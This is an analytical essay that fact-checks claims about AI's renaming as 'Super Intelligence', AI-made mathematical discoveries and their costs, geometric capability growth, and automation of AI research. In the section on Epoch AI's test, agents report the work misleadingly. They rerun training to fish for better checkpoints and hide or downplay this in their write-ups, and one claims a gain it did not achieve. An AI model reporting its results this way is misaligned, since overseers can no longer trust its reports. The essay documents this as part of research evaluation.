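This charge applies less to Hammond, because he wants the new name to lead to new laws and his colleagues write about what those laws should contain. But California's list is awkward for him, because almost none of it concerns Super Intelligence in FAI's sense. Software that recommends firing a warehouse worker can be quite simple, and so can a tool that removes a watermark. The main exception is gene synthesis, where one worry is that a very capable model could help someone design a dangerous organism. If the laws that affect most people are about ordinary AI, a program that concentrates on frontier AI will address few of them. That may be a sensible division of labor, but it is hard to square with the prediction that SI will be the most important policy question of the age.

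### Whether it blurs a word people still need

Trump and Hammond both gave a new meaning to an established term, which most people in the field still use roughly as Bostrom did.

In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, Jason Blazakis argues that the president has entered a dispute about where AI is going. He puts investors such as Marc Andreessen and, with more qualifications, Peter Thiel on one side, because they hope superintelligence will bring extraordinary scientific progress and prosperity. He puts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the other, because they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building it would kill everyone. Though they disagree about nearly everything else, both sides are talking about machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field.

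The government's use makes that conversation harder to follow. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, while the White House is running a competition for children to explore "super intelligence". Someone who learned the term from the White House could think that Sanders wants to ban the software in the competition. The two terms differ in print only by a space and two capital letters, and they sound the same in speech. The more serious danger is that warnings will sound silly. If people have used Super Intelligence for years to write emails and nothing terrible has happened, they may pay less attention when someone tells them that superintelligence could kill them.

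The name also creates a practical problem for the people who have to apply the rules. Dickey, a lawyer who works on privacy and AI, expects organizations to read "SI" in federal documents while statutes, contracts, company policies and the questionnaires they send to suppliers still use "AI". The two terms will refer to the same systems in some settings but not necessarily in all, so someone in each organization will have to keep track of what each term covers.

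Defenders of the change could correctly reply that the old vocabulary was not very precise either, and that the order altered no legal definition. This reply works much better for experts than for the public, who are the audience for most of the documents the order covers. Readers who know which sense a speaker intends will seldom be misled, and lawyers are used to words whose legal meaning differs from their everyday one.

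This objection applies most strongly to FAI, because Hammond has given the word a third meaning without fully giving up the older one. A new word would have avoided this. He could answer that a narrower use at least brings the government's term closer to its earlier meaning, and that a word nobody in Washington recognizes would not help legislators.

One Democrat's complaint about the White House comes close to Hammond's position. On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu of California guaranteed that from next year Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI", though no single representative can guarantee that. He made an exception for frontier language models that have reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it. His exception accepts a separate name for the most capable systems and disputes only how capable they have to be. Hammond thinks today's models have cleared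 the bar. Lieu's "high bar" sounds more like the older one, but he would also apply the name to a model that only came close.

### Whether it overstates what the machines are

The objection from the religious right is more basic than these, because it would apply to a machine of any ability. Sammons (2026) made it in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis* two days after the order. He thinks the president's name "Gulf of America" may be harmless and that "Department of War" accurately describes what the department does, but he objects to the new name for AI because he thinks it is false.

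Sammons argues that AI is remarkably good at mimicking human intelligence, but that anyone who understands what the software is doing can see it is only a simulation. He therefore considers both words of the old name useful, since "intelligence" describes what the machine imitates and "artificial" makes clear that it is an imitation. In his view, calling the machine's intelligence "super" amounts to claiming that it is real and superior to ours, a misunderstanding he warns could have dire consequences. He also finds it Orwellian for one man to try to rename a technology that has carried its name since John McCarthy's Dartmouth conference of 1956. He points out that in Scripture it is God who gives people like Abraham and Peter their new names.

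Sammons and Trump both take "artificial" to mean "fake", which is why Trump wants to drop the word and Sammons wants to keep it. But "artificial" can also mean "made by people", as in artificial light, which is real light. In this sense, the old name left open whether the machine's intelligence was real, which may be one reason people who disagreed about that question could share the name for 70 years.

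Whether the simulation counts as the real thing depends on what it simulates. Unlike a simulated storm, which gets nobody wet, a simulated calculation gives the same answer as any other calculation. Much of what concerns policymakers is more like the calculation. If an agent finds a flaw in a hospital's network and breaks in, the harm is the same whether or not the agent truly understood what it was doing. Hammond can largely sidestep the objection because his definition requires agents to exceed human experts, which is a claim about results. He doesn't say that they think, understand or have minds. The word "intelligence" may still suggest those things to a reader, as it did in the old name.

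Sammons has a stronger case where policy depends on what a machine is as well as what it does. Someone who believes a program is a superior mind may defer to its judgment about a prison sentence or a moral question when a more skeptical person would not. An official name that encourages such deference could do harm even if every claim about performance were correct, and FAI's version would encourage it at least as much as the government's.

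A more modest objection is that AI systems aren't yet good enough to deserve the name. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate". Unlike Sammons's objection, this one would no longer apply if the models improved enough. It is clearly right about the government's use of the term, because most of the systems the order covers will never surpass an expert at more than one thing. Whether it is right about FAI's use depends on evidence about what frontier agents can do.

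### How the change has gone

The White House was slow to follow its own instruction. The menu above its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order linked to a page called "Lead the World in AI" and to AI.gov. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) recorded that the first of these was still there three days after the signing. On 8 October, the day of Trump's "ENEMY" post, the White House was still using the older term, according to an Axios report cited in Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

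None of this technically violated the order. Inside the Suits points out that the order sets no deadline for agencies to finish the switch, so an old web page shows only how quickly an agency is making it.

The State Department went further than most. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, reported on 20 October that an internal cable had extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

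Giella found that by early December officials had mostly complied, but several major agencies were using both terms, sometimes on the same page. The State Department describes Pax Silica, an agreement to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Half of the 12 Office of Science projects on the list have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), whose acronym would change to SXIS under the new term.

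## Whether AI makes major mathematical discoveries quickly and cheaply

Hammond cites no source for his sentence about Fields Medal-worthy discoveries in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars, and no result of that importance from September or October 2026 has turned up with a reported running time and cost that match his. By the day of his post, AI models had solved some problems of that importance, and had solved many lesser ones in a few hours of computing for roughly the price he gives. He seems to have combined the importance of the best results with the cost of the average one.

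Mathematics is a good place to test his broader claim that the models already outdo human experts, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who finds it. Computers can also now do much of the checking. Mathematicians or the models themselves can translate a proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

### Poor arithmetic in 2023

Hammond's starting point, that Claude and ChatGPT struggled with basic arithmetic in April 2023, is about right. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu, Sclar et al., 2023), published the following month, tested language models on problems with several steps. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did so 59% of the time. Both did far worse with longer numbers. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of calculations they had seen in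 training and never learned the general method. Even when the researchers trained an older model specifically on multiplication, it did well only on numbers of the lengths it had practiced.

The study didn't cover Claude, and the models it tested could manage easier sums, so "struggled" is a fair word but "couldn't do arithmetic" would be an overstatement. Multiplication is also an odd measure of mathematical ability, since a pocket calculator does it perfectly but can't prove theorems. Damon Binder gives a better intermediate point in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post on AI and open problems. He recalls that in the summer of 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high school students. Models reached research mathematics about a year later.

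### What the medal rewards

Every four years, the International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal to between two and four people for outstanding work and the promise of more. The committee usually honors a body of work, though one result can dominate. It chose Grigori Perelman in 2006 after he proved the Poincaré conjecture, but he declined the medal. Andrew Wiles never won one, because he was over 40 when he completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

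"Fields Medal-worthy" presumably means that a person under 40 who had found the same result would have been a strong candidate. A program can't win the medal, and the "promise" it recognizes is hard to judge in a model that its maker will replace in a few months. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, would surely qualify.

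Winners of the medal are reluctant to judge AI this way. In September, 25 of them signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agreed that models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", which is most of what Hammond needs. But they called solving problems only a proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories feared that companies mass-producing verdicts of "true" or "false" would damage that process. They also complained about rushed announcements that don't isolate the new methods or properly cite earlier work.

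By their standard, an AI proof can settle a great question and still lack much of what the medal honors. Timothy Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, did not join them and gave his reasons in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). Earlier that month, before reading OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow, he had called the result symbolically "a big moment", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

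### The nearest matches on price and time

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each, which is the best match for Hammond's price. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token.) One result concerned groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Mathematicians had long asked whether finite arrangements can approximate every group, and the model constructed a group that they can't approximate. Other results set new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and on a lattice problem that matters for future encryption.

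These are serious results, and OpenAI considered several of them to be of broad interest across mathematics. Whether any deserves a Fields Medal is a matter of taste. The price is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI used an internal version of Astra, then unreleased, and priced its tokens at the rates for another model, Sol. The company gave no running time and did not mention failed attempts. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

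The best match for discoveries made in an afternoon is OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average result at about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which measures computing rather than exact waiting time. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI gave no price, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimated $100 to $1,000 per result and rated at least three of the results "Fields Medal level".

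Every part of Hammond's sentence applies to a result in this release, but not all to the same result. The release came out less than four weeks before his post and may well be what he had in mind.

The most celebrated paper in the batch concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some trivial exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, so they all lie in a strip of the plane. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's center line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along the strip's edge, and the sliver narrows farther out. OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. The proof has a Lean certificate.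 Frank Calegari, a number theorist quoted by Leech and colleagues, called this "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected without the full hypothesis.

This "quasi-Riemann" theorem has the best claim to a medal of any result in the release, but it doesn't show that AI can make such discoveries cheaply. OpenAI said that it didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

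Another of the biggest results settles a version of a question that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The model proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every equation of the same kind as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. (This one does, since x = 3 and y = 5 is a solution.) Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a fair estimate of its cost would include all three.

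An average over 372 results doesn't reveal much about the hardest of them, and it leaves out the failures. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, which means it produced results on about one in eleven. If a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per result is about eleven times higher, or between about $1,000 and $11,000 on the estimate by Leech and colleagues. By OpenAI's count, only 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, while another 27% settled special cases.

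Binder has since produced figures more favorable to Hammond. He estimates that a solution cost $110 on average for the nine problems where he found usable data. The most expensive took about three times the average amount of computing, which would cost about $330. He warns that these numbers are highly uncertain because the companies release little information about their computing. Translating a proof into Lean so that it can be checked cost much more, about $940 on average across 49 problems. Finding and checking a solution could therefore cost over $1,000.

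All of these prices are low. Binder optimistically estimates that a human researcher would need about four and a half months of full-time work for one such problem, and a mathematician's salary over that time would pay for many failed attempts by a model. If Hammond had written that models solve good research problems for a few thousand dollars, there would be little to dispute.

### The expensive exception

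AI had solved one Millennium Prize problem by 2 November. It is the best documented case, and it took longer than an afternoon and cost more than a few hundred dollars. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers use them for aircraft and weather forecasts, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

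About 10,000 agents worked on this at once, running on an unreleased OpenAI model. They arrived at the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to put it into Lean. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Binder estimates it at $2.7 million. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that, at GPT-6 Astra's public price, the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across every problem they attempted would have cost $15 million. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those tokens, or about $6.5 million. Even Binder's lower figure is around 10,000 times what Hammond's sentence suggests.

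The agents produced the mathematical argument, but people decided where to spend millions of dollars of computing. The staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. After nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They later used OpenAI's Codex to pass the most useful insights from one group to another.

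OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumors, which it later traced to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had solved a version of the problem in which the fluid has no viscosity and an outside force acts on it, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did so first. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before publication, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The rumors alone may have helped, because it's easier to commit that much computing to a problem when others seem to be making progress.

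### Which frontier models

Hammond credits "frontier models" without distinguishing those the public can use from those only a company's own staff can use. The August, September and October results all came from internal models. These are certainly frontier models, but a mathematician with a few hundred dollars couldn't have paid to use one in the autumn.

An October test by First Proof (2026), a project that sets AI systems research problems whose solutions are known to be at most 12 pages long, shows fairly clearly what such a mathematician could have bought. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts graded the anonymized answers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had by then released, solved seven out of ten problems for $36, or about $5 per correct answer. A more elaborate system that an academic team had built on Astra solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much.

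These are probably the best figures for ordinary research mathematics, because independent experts graded the answers and the costs include the failures. They are also much lower than Hammond's. But solving a problem with a 12-page solution is far short of the work that wins a Fields Medal, and the graders found the writing generally weak. Only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

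Public models have kept improving since. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026), a project called LuminaBench used the model GPT-6.2 Astra in late November to solve 15 open problems, with Lean checking the proofs.

### Faster algorithms and what they save

Two of the best-known results from October are in theoretical computer science, for which the International Mathematical Union has a separate prize, the Abacus Medal. Both concern how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

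Matrix multiplication is the simpler one. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is a basic operation in graphics, engineering and AI itself. If each grid has n rows and n columns, the textbook method combines n pairs of numbers for each of the n² entries in the answer, so it takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25, as Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Outside researchers have since proved the result independently.

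For grids with 10,000 rows, the textbook method takes n³ steps, which is a trillion. The previous best method takes n^2.37, about 3 billion, and the new one takes n^2.25, which is 1 billion. These counts ignore constants, the fixed factors that multiply each method's number of steps. Nobody used the earlier record-setting methods on real computers because their constants were so large, and a lower exponent alone doesn't show that the new method is any more practical.

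The other result is *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a paper of 5 October 2026 by the computer scientists Josh Alman of Columbia and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT. It deals with two problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 9, for example, −7, 2 and 5 do. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points on a map. The standard methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ for a map with n points. Despite decades of effort, nobody had lowered either exponent at all, and many other results in the field relied on the assumption that nobody could.

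Claude found an algorithm that lowers both exponents, to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The improvement is too small to be practical. For a list of a trillion numbers, n² is 10^24, and lowering the exponent to 1.9992 saves about 2% of the steps. A computer doing a billion steps per second would take about 32 million years with the old method and 31 million with the new one. Halving the work would require a list of around 10^376 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

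The theoretical importance is much greater. Computer scientists had shown that a fast way of finding triangles in certain networks would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths. Because neither of those seemed to have a faster method, they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard too. Claude found a fast method for a version of the triangle problem, so the old arguments for its difficulty can now be used to solve the other two problems faster. The same arguments also give faster algorithms for many more problems, including one that biologists use to compare the structures of RNA molecules. But the best-known assumption that a problem has no faster method, which concerns a logic problem called CNF-SAT, still stands.

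Both authors had tried similar approaches with other algebraic formulas and failed. Claude succeeded by adapting a 1982 algorithm by Don Coppersmith to skip operations that produce unneeded results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm and made it understandable, while Claude checked the main results in Lean. In a separate note on the write-up that month, Vassilevska Williams identified the model as an internal Anthropic model.

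This work supports Hammond's claim that the models exceed experts, since two leading specialists had been looking in nearly the same place. It also suggests that the medallists' process of simplifying and explaining new ideas can survive. The response to another theorem from OpenAI's October release also suggests this. The theorem excludes Landau–Siegel zeros, a particularly disruptive kind of exception to the expected behavior of the primes. Within a month, mathematicians had posted a series of ever simpler proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had tried for decades to prove the theorem himself, found seeing the proof "quite emotional".

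AI also did much of this simplifying. Ben Green of Oxford, who obtained an especially elegant version by talking with Astra, wrote that "no human originality is claimed". People are learning from these proofs, but they may be contributing a smaller share of the ideas.

### What came after the announcement

Hammond's phrase "Fields Medal-worthy" seemed bold on 2 November but was an understatement within five weeks. On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which Binder calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The full hypothesis gives far more information about the primes than October's partial result. Ignoring constants again, the partial result guarantees that the standard estimate of how many primes there are below 10^16 is off by at most about 10^14, which is about a third of the true number, 2.8 × 10^14. The full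 hypothesis cuts the possible error to around 10^8.

Four days later OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The October method had already achieved that exponent, and the new proof shows that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. Maier reports that Lean has checked the exponent.

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems larger than the whole numbers. In some of these systems a number can break down into primes in more than one way. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how far a system is from having a single factorization for each number, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group should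 occur. A team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to a December Radar Digital report, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Perelman's theorem was about three-dimensional spaces, while this conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but cannot match it smoothly. Lean has checked the main result (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

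Binder tried to measure how unusual this is by ranking open problems according to how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. Of his top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results in his top 300, compared with a quarter of the results people found over the last decade, so the models were not just refuting claims that needed a single clever counterexample, as some people had suspected in the summer.

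The models still have clear limits, as a contest over elliptic curves shows. One such curve is given by the equation y² = x³ − 2. From the solution x = 3, y = 5, a simple geometric construction produces another, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and repeating it produces infinitely many more. Every solution in fractions on this curve comes from that first one, so the curve has rank 1. Curves with more independent starting solutions have a higher rank. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes how AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The new record is impressive, but neither mathematicians nor AI models have worked out whether ranks can grow forever.

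## Whether progress is geometric and AI can automate its own research

Hammond also writes that the technology "now progresses geometrically, with no signs of slowing", that models can work in large teams "for weeks at a time", and that Super Intelligence, in his sense, may come to automate its own research. Good evidence supports geometric growth on software tasks, although the best-known measure of it doesn't work well for the newest models and could miss a slowdown. Teams of thousands of agents exist, and some agent projects last for weeks, but the largest teams on record worked for days. AI seems to be speeding up research in at least one leading company, but this year agents failed two careful tests of whether they can do original AI research alone.

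### Geometric growth and straight lines

A quantity grows geometrically if it multiplies by the same number each period, and steadily if it gains the same amount. Someone whose savings double every year goes from $1 to $2, $4, $8 and $16, while someone who saves a dollar a year goes from $1 to $2, $3, $4 and $5. Both have $2 after the first year, so it takes several periods to tell the two kinds of growth apart.

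Hammond doesn't say which measure of "the technology" is doubling. The best candidate is probably the length of the tasks that models can finish, a measure that the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's "50% time horizon" is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take much less than 12 hours to do such a task.

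In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the leading horizon at about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and six hours in 2025. Each figure is eight to ten times the one before, which is close to a constant ratio. If the horizon had instead kept growing by three and a half minutes a year, as it did between 2022 and 2023, it would have reached 11 minutes in 2025.

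Progress can look much less dramatic on a capability index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Suppose a model with a one-hour horizon scores 100, and each doubling of the horizon adds ten points. Models with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours would then score 100, 110, 120 and 130. The index rises in a straight line while task length grows geometrically, so a company can report steady progress on its index without contradicting Hammond.

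But no index is known to have equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, whereas one more point on a benchmark might reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better. Task length is measured in real units, but nobody knows whether an eight-hour task is twice as hard as a four-hour one. It is therefore safe to say that task length has grown geometrically, but "the technology progresses geometrically" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

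### Whether the growth is slowing

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2024. In January 2026 it expanded its set of tasks and estimated about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. The first rate multiplies the horizon by a little more than three each year, and the second by about seven.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR first estimated 14.5 hours and corrected the figure in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks could measure.

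The tasks are the main problem, because the newest estimates rest on the weakest data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. Long tasks are expensive to build and check, as foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. A forecaster adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR has few very long tasks, and that their human completion times are more often guesses.

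Ten months after Opus 4.6, a doubling time of 4.3 months would take the leading horizon from 12 hours to about 60. If growth had returned to the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would be about 32 hours. A set of tasks that runs out at around 16 hours can't distinguish the two, so it can't be used to test the claim of "no signs of slowing". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

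There was also a specific reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Some of the recent gains came from a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's computing budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

Still, published measurements show no slowdown. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's assessment of public models on the skills that matter for AI research. Hammond's "no signs" is accurate, but the tests have become less able to detect a slowdown.

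The trend is also easy to overinterpret. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart for often implying that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. The chart mostly covers software tasks with clear goals, and a model gets credit for a given task length if it succeeds half the time. Employers would require a much higher success rate, and Narayanan's finding that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy is a reason to expect workplace performance to lag behind what the chart suggests.

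### Large teams and long jobs

The best example of a large team is the group of about 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI in less than four days. The company's staff redirected them along the way.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes was smaller and shorter. About 950 Claude agents went through DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. How much the agents did alone is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. A team there had unpublished work with what he called "essentially the same finding". He thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

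The jobs that lasted weeks were in software. Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub spent about three and a half months rebuilding the software that runs its Copilot agent, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer led most of that work with a team's support, so the agents were not working alone for those months. Agents are also unusually well suited to rewriting an existing program, because they can check the old version at every step to see what the new one should do.

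Hammond says only that models *can* work this way, and nothing in these cases suggests that a large team of agents has to stop after four days. A company that can pay for 10,000 agents for four days can presumably pay for 1,000 for a month. But there is no recorded case yet of a large team staying productive for weeks on an open-ended problem without people redirecting it. "Tirelessly" is fair, since agents don't get tired, but they can keep working in the wrong direction.

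### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI research involves a lot of programming, which the models do well. It also involves choosing questions, having ideas and judging whether an experiment worked. Most tests cover programming or problems with answers a computer can score. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on such tests has made people think recursive self-improvement is closer than it is. Two groups therefore tested agents on whole research projects in 2026.

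The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention they had not seen. SDPO is a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Each had to devise a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

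Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it also slowed training a lot. After adjusting for this and excluding gains from rerunning experiments, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, though the agent claimed it did.

The agents' reports on their own work were more worrying than the scores. Training runs vary by chance, so repeating nearly the same run many times and keeping the best result can make a useless method look good. Both agents did this, and the transcripts show they knew it would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its own repeats in its write-up. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because Lean rejects a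 false proof however many times an agent submits it. In machine learning, a person still has to check the results, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Newer models did better, but probably with help from what they remembered from training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, and it searched the starting code for that name, which suggests it had learned about the paper in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. They also say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

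Epoch AI set a high standard by picking a single technique that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have invented anything as good. The result shows that these agents can't reliably match a successful paper, but not that they add nothing to research. The test also won't stay valid for long, since each new model is likely to have been trained on the paper it's supposed to rediscover.

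Kirgis and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by using unpublished papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

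The authors knew their questions better than any ordinary reviewer, but after months of work they may also have favored their own way of answering them. Two papers are a small sample. But this result and Epoch AI's came from studies with different designs, and both fit a fairly clear picture of mid-2026 agents as strong engineers and weak researchers.

### Whether AI is speeding up the companies

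Agents that can't do research alone could still make human researchers much faster. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for this effect. They held about 15 staff interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

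METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the measured evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If the index works like the one in the example above, the steeper rise in Anthropic's scores means that "geometrically" would understate its recent progress.

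Lewis's objection also applies here, because "1.9 times as fast" assumes that points at the top of the index are worth the same as points lower down. METR found a ratio of only 1.4 for models from all developers together. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI rather than to more money, people and computing. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI is responsible for about 0.8 of the increase. Readers can't check this guess very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could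 help other AI developers go faster.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under double the pace and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

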